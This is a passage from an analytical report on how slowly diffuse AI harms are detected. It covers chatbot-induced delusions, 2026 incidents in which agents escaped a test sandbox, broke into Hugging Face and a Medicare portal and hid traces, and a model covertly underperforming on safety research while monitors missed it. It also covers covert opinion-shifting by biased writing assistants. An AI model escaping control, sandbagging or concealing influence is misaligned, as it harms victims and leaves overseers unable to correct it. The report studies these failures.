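Reality distortion most often occurred when Claude sycophantically validated ideas that users had proposed; Claude seldom invented the false beliefs itself. Some users came to believe that relatives and intelligence agencies were coordinating against them. In cases of value distortion, Claude often judged people it knew only from the user's account, such as by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In cases of action distortion, Claude typically wrote complete messages to romantic interests or relatives, and the users appeared to send them unchanged.

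The percentages depend on how accurately Opus rates conversations. To check this, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales (the three distortions and four aggravating conditions, such as vulnerability). Opus matched the human exactly in 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale random guesses would come within one level of evenly spread labels about 63% of the time. A more serious problem is that the team deliberately filled the test set with severe cases, so it can't show how often Opus mistakenly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. One such error in every 1,300 conversations would be enough to produce the entire 0.076%, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to detect an error that rare.

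There were errors in the other direction too. In a separate check, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full rating would have marked as moderate or severe for at least one distortion. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture and should not be read as precise rates. We would treat 0.076% as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The absence of actualised value distortion is even weaker evidence. The team tuned the detectors for the other two kinds on a handful of real examples, but they found no example of this kind to tune the third detector on. (The paper reports user ratings for such cases in a separate dataset, so the detector evidently flagged some there.) Sharma and colleagues say that finding none in the main sample is not evidence of absence. Their method relies on the user recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone may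 come back to complain about a message they regret sending, but a person whose values have changed will judge the change by the new values and may well approve of it. The method is therefore least able to find changed values, which are among the most worrying forms that diffuse influence could take.

### Why users' ratings point the wrong way

Claude's users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same analysis to more than 500,000 of these rated conversations. About 80% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of distortion.

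In the actualised cases, users who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values rated the conversations well below the baseline. Many had sent a message that Claude drafted and quickly regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". But users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and often of having acted on it, still rated the conversations above the baseline. Someone who thinks Claude has helped to expose a conspiracy has good reason to give the conversation a thumbs-up.

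Ratings can therefore help a developer find harms that users recognise, but users who have adopted a false belief from a chatbot rate the conversation highly. If a model slightly shifted users' political opinions, we should expect their ratings to be similarly high.

The ratings are limited evidence because people choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users might also rate any long personal conversation highly, whether or not it distorted their beliefs. Still, if people had noticed these distortions and disliked them, we would expect low ratings, and the ratings were high.

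It is less clear that training on human preferences makes the problem worse. A signal based on users' ratings seems to have contributed to the sycophancy in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues tested a different signal, an Anthropic preference model, which scores replies and had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger sets. Choosing from more replies did not much change how common disempowering ones were, so the preference model was neither pushing Claude towards disempowerment nor filtering it out.

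One of these test conversations shows how debatable the category is. An overwhelmed user who has not eaten by early afternoon asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop working and eat. Another gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best. The team's grader classed the first reply as supporting disempowerment, but the preference model scored it higher than the second. Many people would also prefer the first reply. Any count of disempowering conversations therefore depends on a view of how much deference is healthy.

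### A rise found in retrospect

The team also analysed 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 and found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actualised reality distortion also increased that summer, reaching about 1% of rated conversations by August before partly receding. The paper appeared in January 2026, about seven months after the sharp increase.

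Nobody has established the cause of the increase. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months. A change caused by the release alone should have appeared at once. The team could test one other explanation, that people had begun to rate more conversations about sensitive subjects. People had done so, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so this cannot fully explain the increase.

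The remaining explanations are harder to separate. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to describe their troubles. As models improved, people also had fewer coding failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. User vulnerability rose more than any other aggravating condition, which fits a change in who was giving feedback or in how much they disclosed. Half a million conversations were not enough to show which explanations were right without a comparable group of users who had kept the older models.

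Other indicators improved over the same period. The share of positive ratings rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next. A manager watching those two indicators would have concluded that things were going well. That conclusion may have been right, since the apparent worsening elsewhere in the data might come entirely from a change in who was rating, but the manager would have had no way to tell.

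The team could look back only because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, which it deletes after a limited time. Opus 4.5, which assessed the conversations, was new in November 2025. An earlier model could probably have done the work more roughly in June, and Clio had existed since 2024, but somebody would first have had to define disempowerment and decide to look for it.

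### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's first public estimates of the share of users who show signs of distress or dependence. Converting these shares into numbers of people assumes 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
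| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers should not be added. The message share for suicide uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, had outside mental health experts review them, and used them to estimate how often the problems appeared in its traffic. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project, mostly by writing or assessing the model's replies. When several clinicians judged the same reply, they agreed on whether it was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI warned that its prevalence estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

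Outsiders cannot check the figures. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation first published in The Observer, reports that members of OpenAI's council on wellbeing did not know how the company had arrived at the psychosis figure. OpenAI had not disclosed how it detected delusions in conversations or how it defined AI-associated delusions.

We also can't tell from the 0.07% how much illness ChatGPT causes. It represents 560,000 users, which is 140 times the 4,000 or so who would have a first episode of psychosis in any given week anyway. But those 560,000 include people who were already ill, people with mania and an unknown number flagged by mistake. The figure is close to Anthropic's 0.076% only by coincidence, because OpenAI counted users in a week and Anthropic counted conversations.

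OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests and said its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies in these areas. This figure measures how well replies follow OpenAI's guidelines. Better replies probably help, but the company did not report whether fewer users became ill or dependent.

OpenAI's later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports improvements in the model's replies but does not update the 2025 estimates. Sharma and colleagues did not publish a continuing series either, so the public has one-time estimates for two companies' products, made with different methods and units.

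### Why most alarms can be false

Any automatic detector has difficulty with rare harms. Suppose a developer runs one on a million conversations, of which 760 (0.076%) are real cases. The detector catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. Both rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a judgment this subjective.

| Per million conversations | Real cases | Other conversations |
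|---|---|---|
| Total | 760 | 999,240 |
| Flagged | 684 | 9,992 |
| Not flagged | 76 | 989,248 |

The detector flags 10,676 conversations, and only 684 of them, about 6%, are real cases. At 100 million conversations a day, staff would face more than a million alarms. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

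In Sharma and colleagues' study, Opus rated only 0.076% of all conversations as severe for reality distortion, so the false-alarm rate for those ratings can't have been as high as 1%. The example applies better to a detector that uses little compute and runs continuously on all traffic, as early warning would require.

False alarms often have an ordinary explanation. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers frequently flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Sharma and colleagues' detector for users who treat Claude as an authority also picked up users who had told Claude to call them "Master".

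Running a second detector with the same accuracy on the 10,676 flagged conversations would help. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 86% of the conversations flagged twice would be real cases, though the second check would also miss some, leaving 616 of the original 760. But the mistakes would probably be related, because if one model mistakes a story for a delusion, another may well do the same.

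A developer interested only in the overall rate could subtract the expected number of false alarms instead of sorting the alarms. For a rare harm, this requires knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. In the example, a developer who believed the rate was 0.9% instead of 1% would estimate the true prevalence at 0.19%, two and a half times the correct figure. If the developer believed it was 1.1%, the estimate would be negative.

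Changes in the rate of harm are easier to measure than the rate itself, provided the detector's errors stay constant. But a new model may write in a different style, and users may bring it different problems. Either could change the false-alarm rate just when the developer wants to know whether the new model is doing harm.

### What a transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues rated conversations one at a time, but harm can build up across many. In March 2026, Futurism reported on a study led by Jared Moore of Stanford University that examined individual users' histories. Nineteen users who said that chatbots had harmed them supplied 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 each, which let the team examine how each relationship developed. For example, after a chatbot expressed romantic interest or claimed to have feelings, the conversation tended to last about twice as long. More than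 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. However, these users had already recognised the harm and come forward, so the study can't show how common such histories are.

Developers could follow users in a similar way. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues' study to single conversations, but Anthropic can link Clio's results to accounts when it investigates abuse. OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about serious warning signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, so that ChatGPT can take an earlier conversation into account in a later one. Extending these notes to gradual changes of opinion would mean keeping records of what users believe, which many people would reasonably find worse than the problem.

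Even a user's complete conversation history might not expose diffuse influence. If each of 250 conversations moved someone's view by a tiny amount, a rater could correctly judge every one harmless. To detect the influence, an analyst would have to compare what the model tends to recommend across all its users, and would have to know which recommendations to compare.

Bulk analysis only partly removes the need to guess which harms to look for. Sharma and colleagues had a model summarise whatever in a set of conversations related to human empowerment, clustered the summaries, and derived three kinds of distortion from the clusters and their own reasoning. But they had already chosen empowerment as the subject. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. Researchers are less likely to think of a gentler harm as a category. The rater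 in the Anthropic study was a Claude model assessing Claude's conversations, so its ratings may reflect some of the assistant's own assumptions about what a reasonable answer looks like.

A transcript also doesn't record the user's life outside the chat. Pulitzer Center describes a British sign-maker, Jim, who talked for hours a day to xAI's chatbot Grok. He stopped sleeping, and his family took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home each time. They encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. After he went into a psychiatric facility in April 2025, he told Grok that he had been detained. His doctors now believe that the chatbot use led to his psychotic episode, but nobody made the connection for months. Neither xAI, which held the conversations, nor the doctors, who saw the symptoms, had all the evidence.

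## Is diffuse harm the failure least likely to give timely warning?

Other failures may be even harder to catch in time than diffuse harm. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) can break into another company's computers over a weekend. A model that hid its intentions well enough might give no sign of trouble until nobody could stop it.

We can state the claim about diffuse harm like this: if an AI system is going to cause serious harm, people able to act are less likely to recognise it while they can still correct it when the harm is diffuse than when it takes any other form. This says nothing about how likely diffuse harm is, or how bad. A warning is timely if the following quantity is positive:

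time until the harm becomes irreversible − detection lag − time needed to respond

A long detection lag therefore doesn't show that diffuse harm is the failure least likely to give timely warning. Two examples with invented numbers show why. If a change in a society's values takes 20 years to become entrenched, and people need five years to notice it and five more to respond, they have ten years to spare. If an escaped AI system puts itself beyond anyone's control within a day and its developer notices after nine days, the warning comes eight days too late, although the lag is about 200 times shorter.

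We know something about how long harms take to detect, but very little about how long each kind takes to become irreversible. It therefore helps to compare failures by who sees them first, how soon, whether they recur while people can still correct them, and whether people can undo the harm.

### How long the 2026 agent incidents took to surface

An acute failure happens at an identifiable time and place. The best-documented example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of the sandbox, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into parts of the company's systems between 11 and 13 July.

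Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its staff and their AI agents had already stopped it by the time the two companies shared what they knew, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's systems. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers.

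Attribution was quick because the two companies' records matched exactly, so nobody had to estimate how many break-ins Hugging Face would have suffered anyway. Attributing a case of psychosis to a chatbot is harder because it requires estimating how many cases would have occurred without the chatbot.

The break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to surface. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a portal for Medicare statistics. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), by Information Age, draws on documents released by the Australian government and dates the breach to 19 June. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, didn't notice. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but OpenAI didn't email the agency until 10 September. The email went to an address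 for public tip-offs, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*.

Transluce, an outside AI oversight lab, found other cases by examining thousands of public requests to a web security service. Agents had tested websites for weaknesses when they could not get data by normal means. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* describes agents that were trying to get a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library and sent seven such probes, which apparently failed. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Transluce's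 findings on 24 September.

| Incident (2026) | Counting from | Counting to | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break-in begins, 11 July | Hugging Face announces it, 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | Break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI links it to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | Breach, 19 June | OpenAI has a record of it, 12 August | At most 54 days |
| Medicare portal | Breach, 19 June | OpenAI emails the agency, 10 September | 83 days |
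| New Mexico library | Probes, 25–26 May | Press report, 24 September | About 4 months |
| Earliest activity that Transluce found | 6 March | Press report, 24 September | About 6½ months |

A larger collection shows a similar pattern. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harmful things their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Companies often know about an incident before they disclose it, so this figure probably overstates how long they took to notice. But it could also understate that time, because the list omits incidents that have not yet come to light, including recent ones that may take a year to surface.

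The Hugging Face lag also looks longer when measured from an earlier starting point. Around 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, a team at the company saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, engineers took the affected server offline, but cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not appreciate the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and it accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. California's attorney general, who sued the company on 16 November, alleges that it ignored or missed such signs (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

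These missed signals show that acute failures can recur many times before one does lasting damage. His complaint also cites more than 80 times that agents escaped OpenAI's control during tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. Even so, there were many chances to learn. OpenAI could also repair much of the damage. It deleted accounts the agents had created, rebuilt the compromised systems, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

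Attacks have continued since then. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent trying to get the company's cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies.

### When acute failures are small and scattered

Some agent activity was harder to notice because each site received only a little of it. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a German-language wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Further Reuters reporting, carried by The Express Tribune (2026), describes similar activity on more than ten other sites that was in some respects closer to spam than to hacking. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian nonprofit, identified 18 sites that agents had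 used between May and July. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a forensics company, Asymmetric Security, traced agents to 55 websites over a period from March to 20 September. Most of the data they took was public. The owner of one of these sites might see some odd requests, but would have little reason to suspect an AI company or to ask the owners of the other 54.

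Once investigators knew what to look for, they found more cases quickly. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave his own AI agent the data behind the first Reuters report and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the other agents had used. Within a few hours he was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Asymmetric had begun its investigation only days before publishing.

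Investigators could recover events months later because the agents had left traces that no ordinary visitor would leave. A chatbot reply that nudges someone's opinion looks like any other reply, so even a developer who has stored every word has no odd name or repeated phrase to search for. No single observer saw much of the scattered agent incidents, as with diffuse harm, but the incidents were far easier to reconstruct.

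### A failure that stays hidden until it succeeds

Concealed failures may give as little warning as diffuse harm, or even less. A misaligned model that can tell when its developers are testing it has reason to behave well until it can act without being stopped. If it misbehaves early, they will retrain it or shut it down, but if it behaves well, they will give it more access and more important work. Its first visible failure would then be irreversible, so any delay in detecting it would be too long.

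Diffuse harm is the failure least likely to give timely warning only if we exclude perfectly concealed failures, which by definition give no warning. That definition doesn't tell us whether real systems can conceal failures that well. So far, they seem able to hide some things, but imperfectly.

OpenAI's researchers found an example in GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On safety research tasks, Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the automated monitors flagged no misalignment. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work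 on making AI more capable. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description.

The reason for the gap is unclear. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model finds these tasks dubious but avoids refusing openly. Staff suspected the problem from individual sessions but needed a matched comparison to measure it. The monitors, which also read individual sessions, missed it. Concealed and diffuse problems are similarly hard to detect, because in both cases each piece of work can look acceptable by itself.

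Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that the company would probably not catch Astra if it covertly tried to underperform. OpenAI's safety overview adds that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, and Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs that the later GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested.

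These findings are themselves a warning. A perfectly concealed failure gives no warning of its own, but developers can learn that the danger exists from weaker models that hide things badly. This helps only if clumsy attempts at concealment come first and developers respond to them before a model learns to hide well.

Diffuse harm may not be the failure least likely to give timely warning, because deliberate deception can also escape detection. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, tried to train models not to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that the training reduced this behaviour without eliminating it, and that OpenAI warned such training could teach a model to scheme more covertly. A drop in detected deception could therefore mean that models deceive less or that they hide it better. A LessWrong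 post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that good results on many of OpenAI's published safety tests do not show that Astra is aligned. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI acknowledged on 3 December 2026 that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can recognise the tests.

Real incidents may not fit into one class. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that Asymmetric found some agents had deleted or blocked access to records of their activity, but could not establish whether they meant to hide what they had done or were working around the constraints of a test. A model could also conceal an influence that it spreads across millions of conversations.

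### What makes diffuse harm slow to notice

A failure can be spread across many people and still be noticed quickly. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached all of ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI began rolling it back within four days because the change was abrupt and users could see it.

Diffuse harm is usually harder to notice because it tends to have other properties. It often begins gradually, it is often unfelt (the people it affects do not know about it), and it may produce no severe cases. A failure can have any of these properties without the others, and each removes a different source of warning.

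When a change starts gradually, users can't notice it by comparing this week's chatbot with last week's. Users of the April update could remember a less flattering ChatGPT, but someone whose chatbot becomes slightly more flattering every month gets used to each version before the next arrives. Developers have the same problem if they test each version only against the one before. Suppose 20 successive updates each move support for some policy by a tenth of a percentage point in the same direction. By the sample-size rule used earlier for opinion shifts, detecting one of these steps takes 4 million people in each group, while detecting the total shift of two points takes only 10,000. But the developer can test for the total shift only if some randomly chosen users have stayed on the original version throughout.

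People don't complain about harm they don't feel. OpenAI's agents broke into both Hugging Face and Services Australia, two identifiable victims. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, while Services Australia had to be told about it after 83 days. Part of the difference is surely scale, since the attack on Hugging Face was much larger and more disruptive. Still, the Medicare case at Services Australia shows that an abrupt failure at a single known place can stay hidden for months if the victim feels no effects. OpenAI discovered it by searching its records for agents that had done forbidden things. If an AI slightly shifted people's opinions, the developer would have no forbidden act to search for.

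Severe cases can reveal a small shift in a whole population, because such a shift can greatly increase the number of people at the extreme. Suppose everyone could be scored on how firmly they hold some delusional idea, the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and chatbots raise every score by a tenth of a standard deviation. Few people would notice the change in themselves or their friends. But the number of people more than three standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 1,350 per million to about 1,870, or by 38%. If people at that extreme tend to end up in hospital, doctors could notice the increase.

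This warning depends on somebody noticing the extreme cases, which is less likely when the extreme is a very firm view on tax policy rather than a condition that puts someone in hospital. There would also be little signal if the influence acted mainly on people in the middle, for example by persuading undecided voters but not committed ones. Most of the worrying examples of diffuse influence seem to be like this, since their importance comes from the number of people who move a little.

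The properties also tend to occur together, because an effect that is small for each person will usually go unfelt and often produce no emergencies. That is probably why people treat "diffuse" as implying the others, though the April update shows it doesn't.

### Why chatbot delusions were an easier case

Chatbot delusions were diffuse, and many users did not recognise what was happening to them. But the delusions were easier to notice than the influence we are worried about here, because some people went to hospital and some died, which drew the attention of doctors, relatives and reporters. The Danish and Vanderbilt studies could find cases only because those patients had reached psychiatric services. If the chatbots had just made people a little more credulous, neither team would have had records to search.

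Strangeness as well as severity drew attention to the chatbot harms. The emails that alerted OpenAI's leaders in March 2025 were strange messages from people excited about what ChatGPT had revealed to them. A user who has become slightly more willing to let a chatbot settle moral questions has no reason to write to the chief executive, and a relative who noticed the change would have no reason to post about it on Reddit.

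Emotional dependence offers a rough comparison because it is usually less dramatic than a delusion. Some Replika users described relying on AI companions in 2020, about five years before OpenAI published its first estimate of heightened attachment in October 2025. Østergaard's warning about delusions came only about two years before the same publication. We don't put much weight on this comparison, because far fewer people used AI companions in 2020 and Replika was another company's product. But it is consistent with milder harms taking longer to be measured.

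If an easier case took weeks to years, we should expect a harder one to take longer, other things being equal. The main weakness in this argument is that detection may be faster now than in 2023, when hardly anyone was looking for chatbot delusions. Developers now have tools for examining conversations in bulk, and Anthropic has already used them to search for distortions of belief and judgment too mild to put anyone in hospital. A developer who deliberately measured some kind of influence might find it sooner than anyone found the delusions. The chatbot delay is therefore useful mainly for estimating how long influence will go unnoticed when nobody is looking for it.

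Severe cases can also draw attention away from mild ones. If hospitalisations fell after a safer model came out, a company might reasonably think it had dealt with the problem, even if a milder effect continued among everyone else.

### How the classes of failure compare

| Class of failure | Who sees it first | How soon | Does it recur while people can still correct it? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
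| Acute, such as agent break-ins | The victim, the developer or outside investigators | Days to about six months in the 2026 cases | Yes, so far | Mostly, so far |
| Diffuse but abrupt and visible, such as the April 2025 update | Users | Days | Yes, in many conversations at once | The developer can restore an old model within a day or so |
| Diffuse with some severe cases, such as chatbot delusions | Relatives, doctors and reporters | Weeks to years | Yes | Partly, but not the deaths |
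| Diffuse, gradual and unfelt | Perhaps nobody, unless a researcher measures it | Unknown | Constantly, but each occurrence looks harmless | The developer can change the model, but people may keep their new views |
| Concealed until decisive | Nobody | Too late, by definition | No, though weaker models may reveal the danger | No |

The claim is not true of all diffuse harm. Concealed failures give less warning, and an abrupt, visible change can affect everyone and still come to light within days. But apart from concealed failures, we think harm that is diffuse, gradual and unfelt gives the least warning. An acute failure usually leaves a victim, a date or a record that investigators can find later. Diffuse harm of this kind may leave nothing to find until somebody compares the people affected with people who were not.

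OpenAI's agents escaped control dozens of times, and any one of those episodes could have alerted the company to the wider problem. Diffuse influence might recur in a billion conversations, but the last would be no more revealing than the first, so the repetition would help only someone who was already measuring the total effect.

We have to argue for this ranking mostly from how detection works, because there is no confirmed case of AI influence that was diffuse, gradual and unfelt, and so no lag to put in the table. We should expect this absence if the ranking is right, since most such cases would go unrecorded, but also if they have never happened. Only deliberate measurement could tell these possibilities apart. It would be good evidence against the ranking if several large studies looked for such shifts and found none, or found them within weeks of a model's release.

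Acute failures could also be worse than the 2026 cases suggest. Those incidents were survivable, and the agents were mostly trying to find data or cheat on tests. If an AI system caused a catastrophe at its first serious attempt, being able to reconstruct the event afterwards would not help. The record of small failures makes a complete surprise less likely, but OpenAI had several alarms before the attack on Hugging Face and still did not prevent it.

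The best argument that diffuse harm could still give timely warning is that it develops gradually, which leaves people longer to notice it. Even a lag of several years might be short enough to act in time. How much this helps depends on whether people can reverse the effects once they find them. A developer can replace a model overnight, but the people who have to decide that its influence was harmful may be among those it influenced, in which case the extra years may not help much.

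## Can AI shift people's views without their noticing?

The concern about diffuse influence rests on the assumption that people often fail to notice when an AI has changed their minds. Experiments can test this because the researchers choose which opinion to promote and keep a comparison group. But people can fail to notice that an assistant favours one side, that their own opinion has moved, or that they are talking to an AI at all, and few studies check all three.

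### Writing assistants that take a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others used an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group, and that it is bad when helping another. Afterwards everyone gave their own opinion in a survey.

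In the unaided group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who used the favourable assistant. On average, each assistant moved opinion towards the view it promoted by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people who used the favourable assistant would view social media more favourably than the unaided average, instead of 50%.

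Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias, although it was strong. Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported the intended side. Yet only 10% of the participants who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed, 30% said so, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. About a third of the participants who agreed with the assistant thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with a fifth of those who disagreed.

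People were least likely to notice a bias they shared, so a model that strengthens opinions people already hold would probably attract even fewer objections than this one did. We should be a little careful with these percentages, because the team asked people about their earlier opinions only after the writing task, and the assistant had affected those answers too.

The researchers could easily see the shift because they had about 500 people in each group, and by the sample-size rule used earlier, 400 are enough to detect a change of ten percentage points. The writers, who had nothing to compare themselves with, could not see it.

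Several members of the same team later ran a larger study, which Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing, some of them with an assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those people ended up nearly half a point closer to the position it promoted than the opinions of people who wrote unaided.

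Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing and got no suggestions as they typed. Their views shifted less, so the information in the arguments can't explain the whole effect of the suggestions. People may partly infer what they think from what they find themselves writing, or they may adjust their opinions to match their text. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

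Roughly 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is weaker than the others because people chose for themselves whether to accept the assistant's words. But in the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the assistant's position, which would make self-selection a less likely explanation for their shift.

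The second experiment fixed the main weakness of the 2023 study by measuring the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards the assistant's, while the control group's did not. Most users again described the assistant as reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the investigators, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

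All these assistants had instructions to be one-sided, and an ordinary product may be less biased, or unbiased. *IssueBench* (2025) tests models without such instructions. Its roughly 2.5 million prompts combine 212 political issues with 3,916 templates taken from real requests for writing help. On a subset of 20 issues, every model tested was closer to the opinions of US Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. Real assistants therefore do lean, and in similar directions, but nobody has measured how much a lean of that size shifts the views of people who write with them.

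### Do warnings help?

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias beforehand and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither measurably reduced the shift in opinion, which suggests that ignorance of the bias was not the problem. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The failed debriefing is more worrying for anyone who hopes to correct an influence after discovering it, because those participants learned what had happened within minutes and still kept their new opinions.

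The experiment may have been too small to rule out a partial benefit from the warning or debriefing. If the 1,097 participants were split evenly between writing unaided, using the assistant, using it with a warning and using it with a debriefing, each group had about 275 people. By the sample-size rule, groups of this size can reliably detect differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the whole effect in the 2023 study. Measuring opinions beforehand will have made the test more sensitive, but it could still have missed a warning that removed a third of the effect.

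Warnings seem to work better when a chatbot is openly arguing. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation, and it persuaded them less when they had reason to think it was politically biased. Someone listening to an argument can discount it or argue back, but someone composing a sentence is focused on writing it and may have no particular claim to reject.

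### Chatbots with a hidden goal

Chatbots can also favour one side while appearing to help somebody decide. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. They gave opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divided a city's budget between services. Both their opinions and their budgets moved towards the biased chatbot's politics, even when their own politics were the opposite. People who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, though the relationship was weak.

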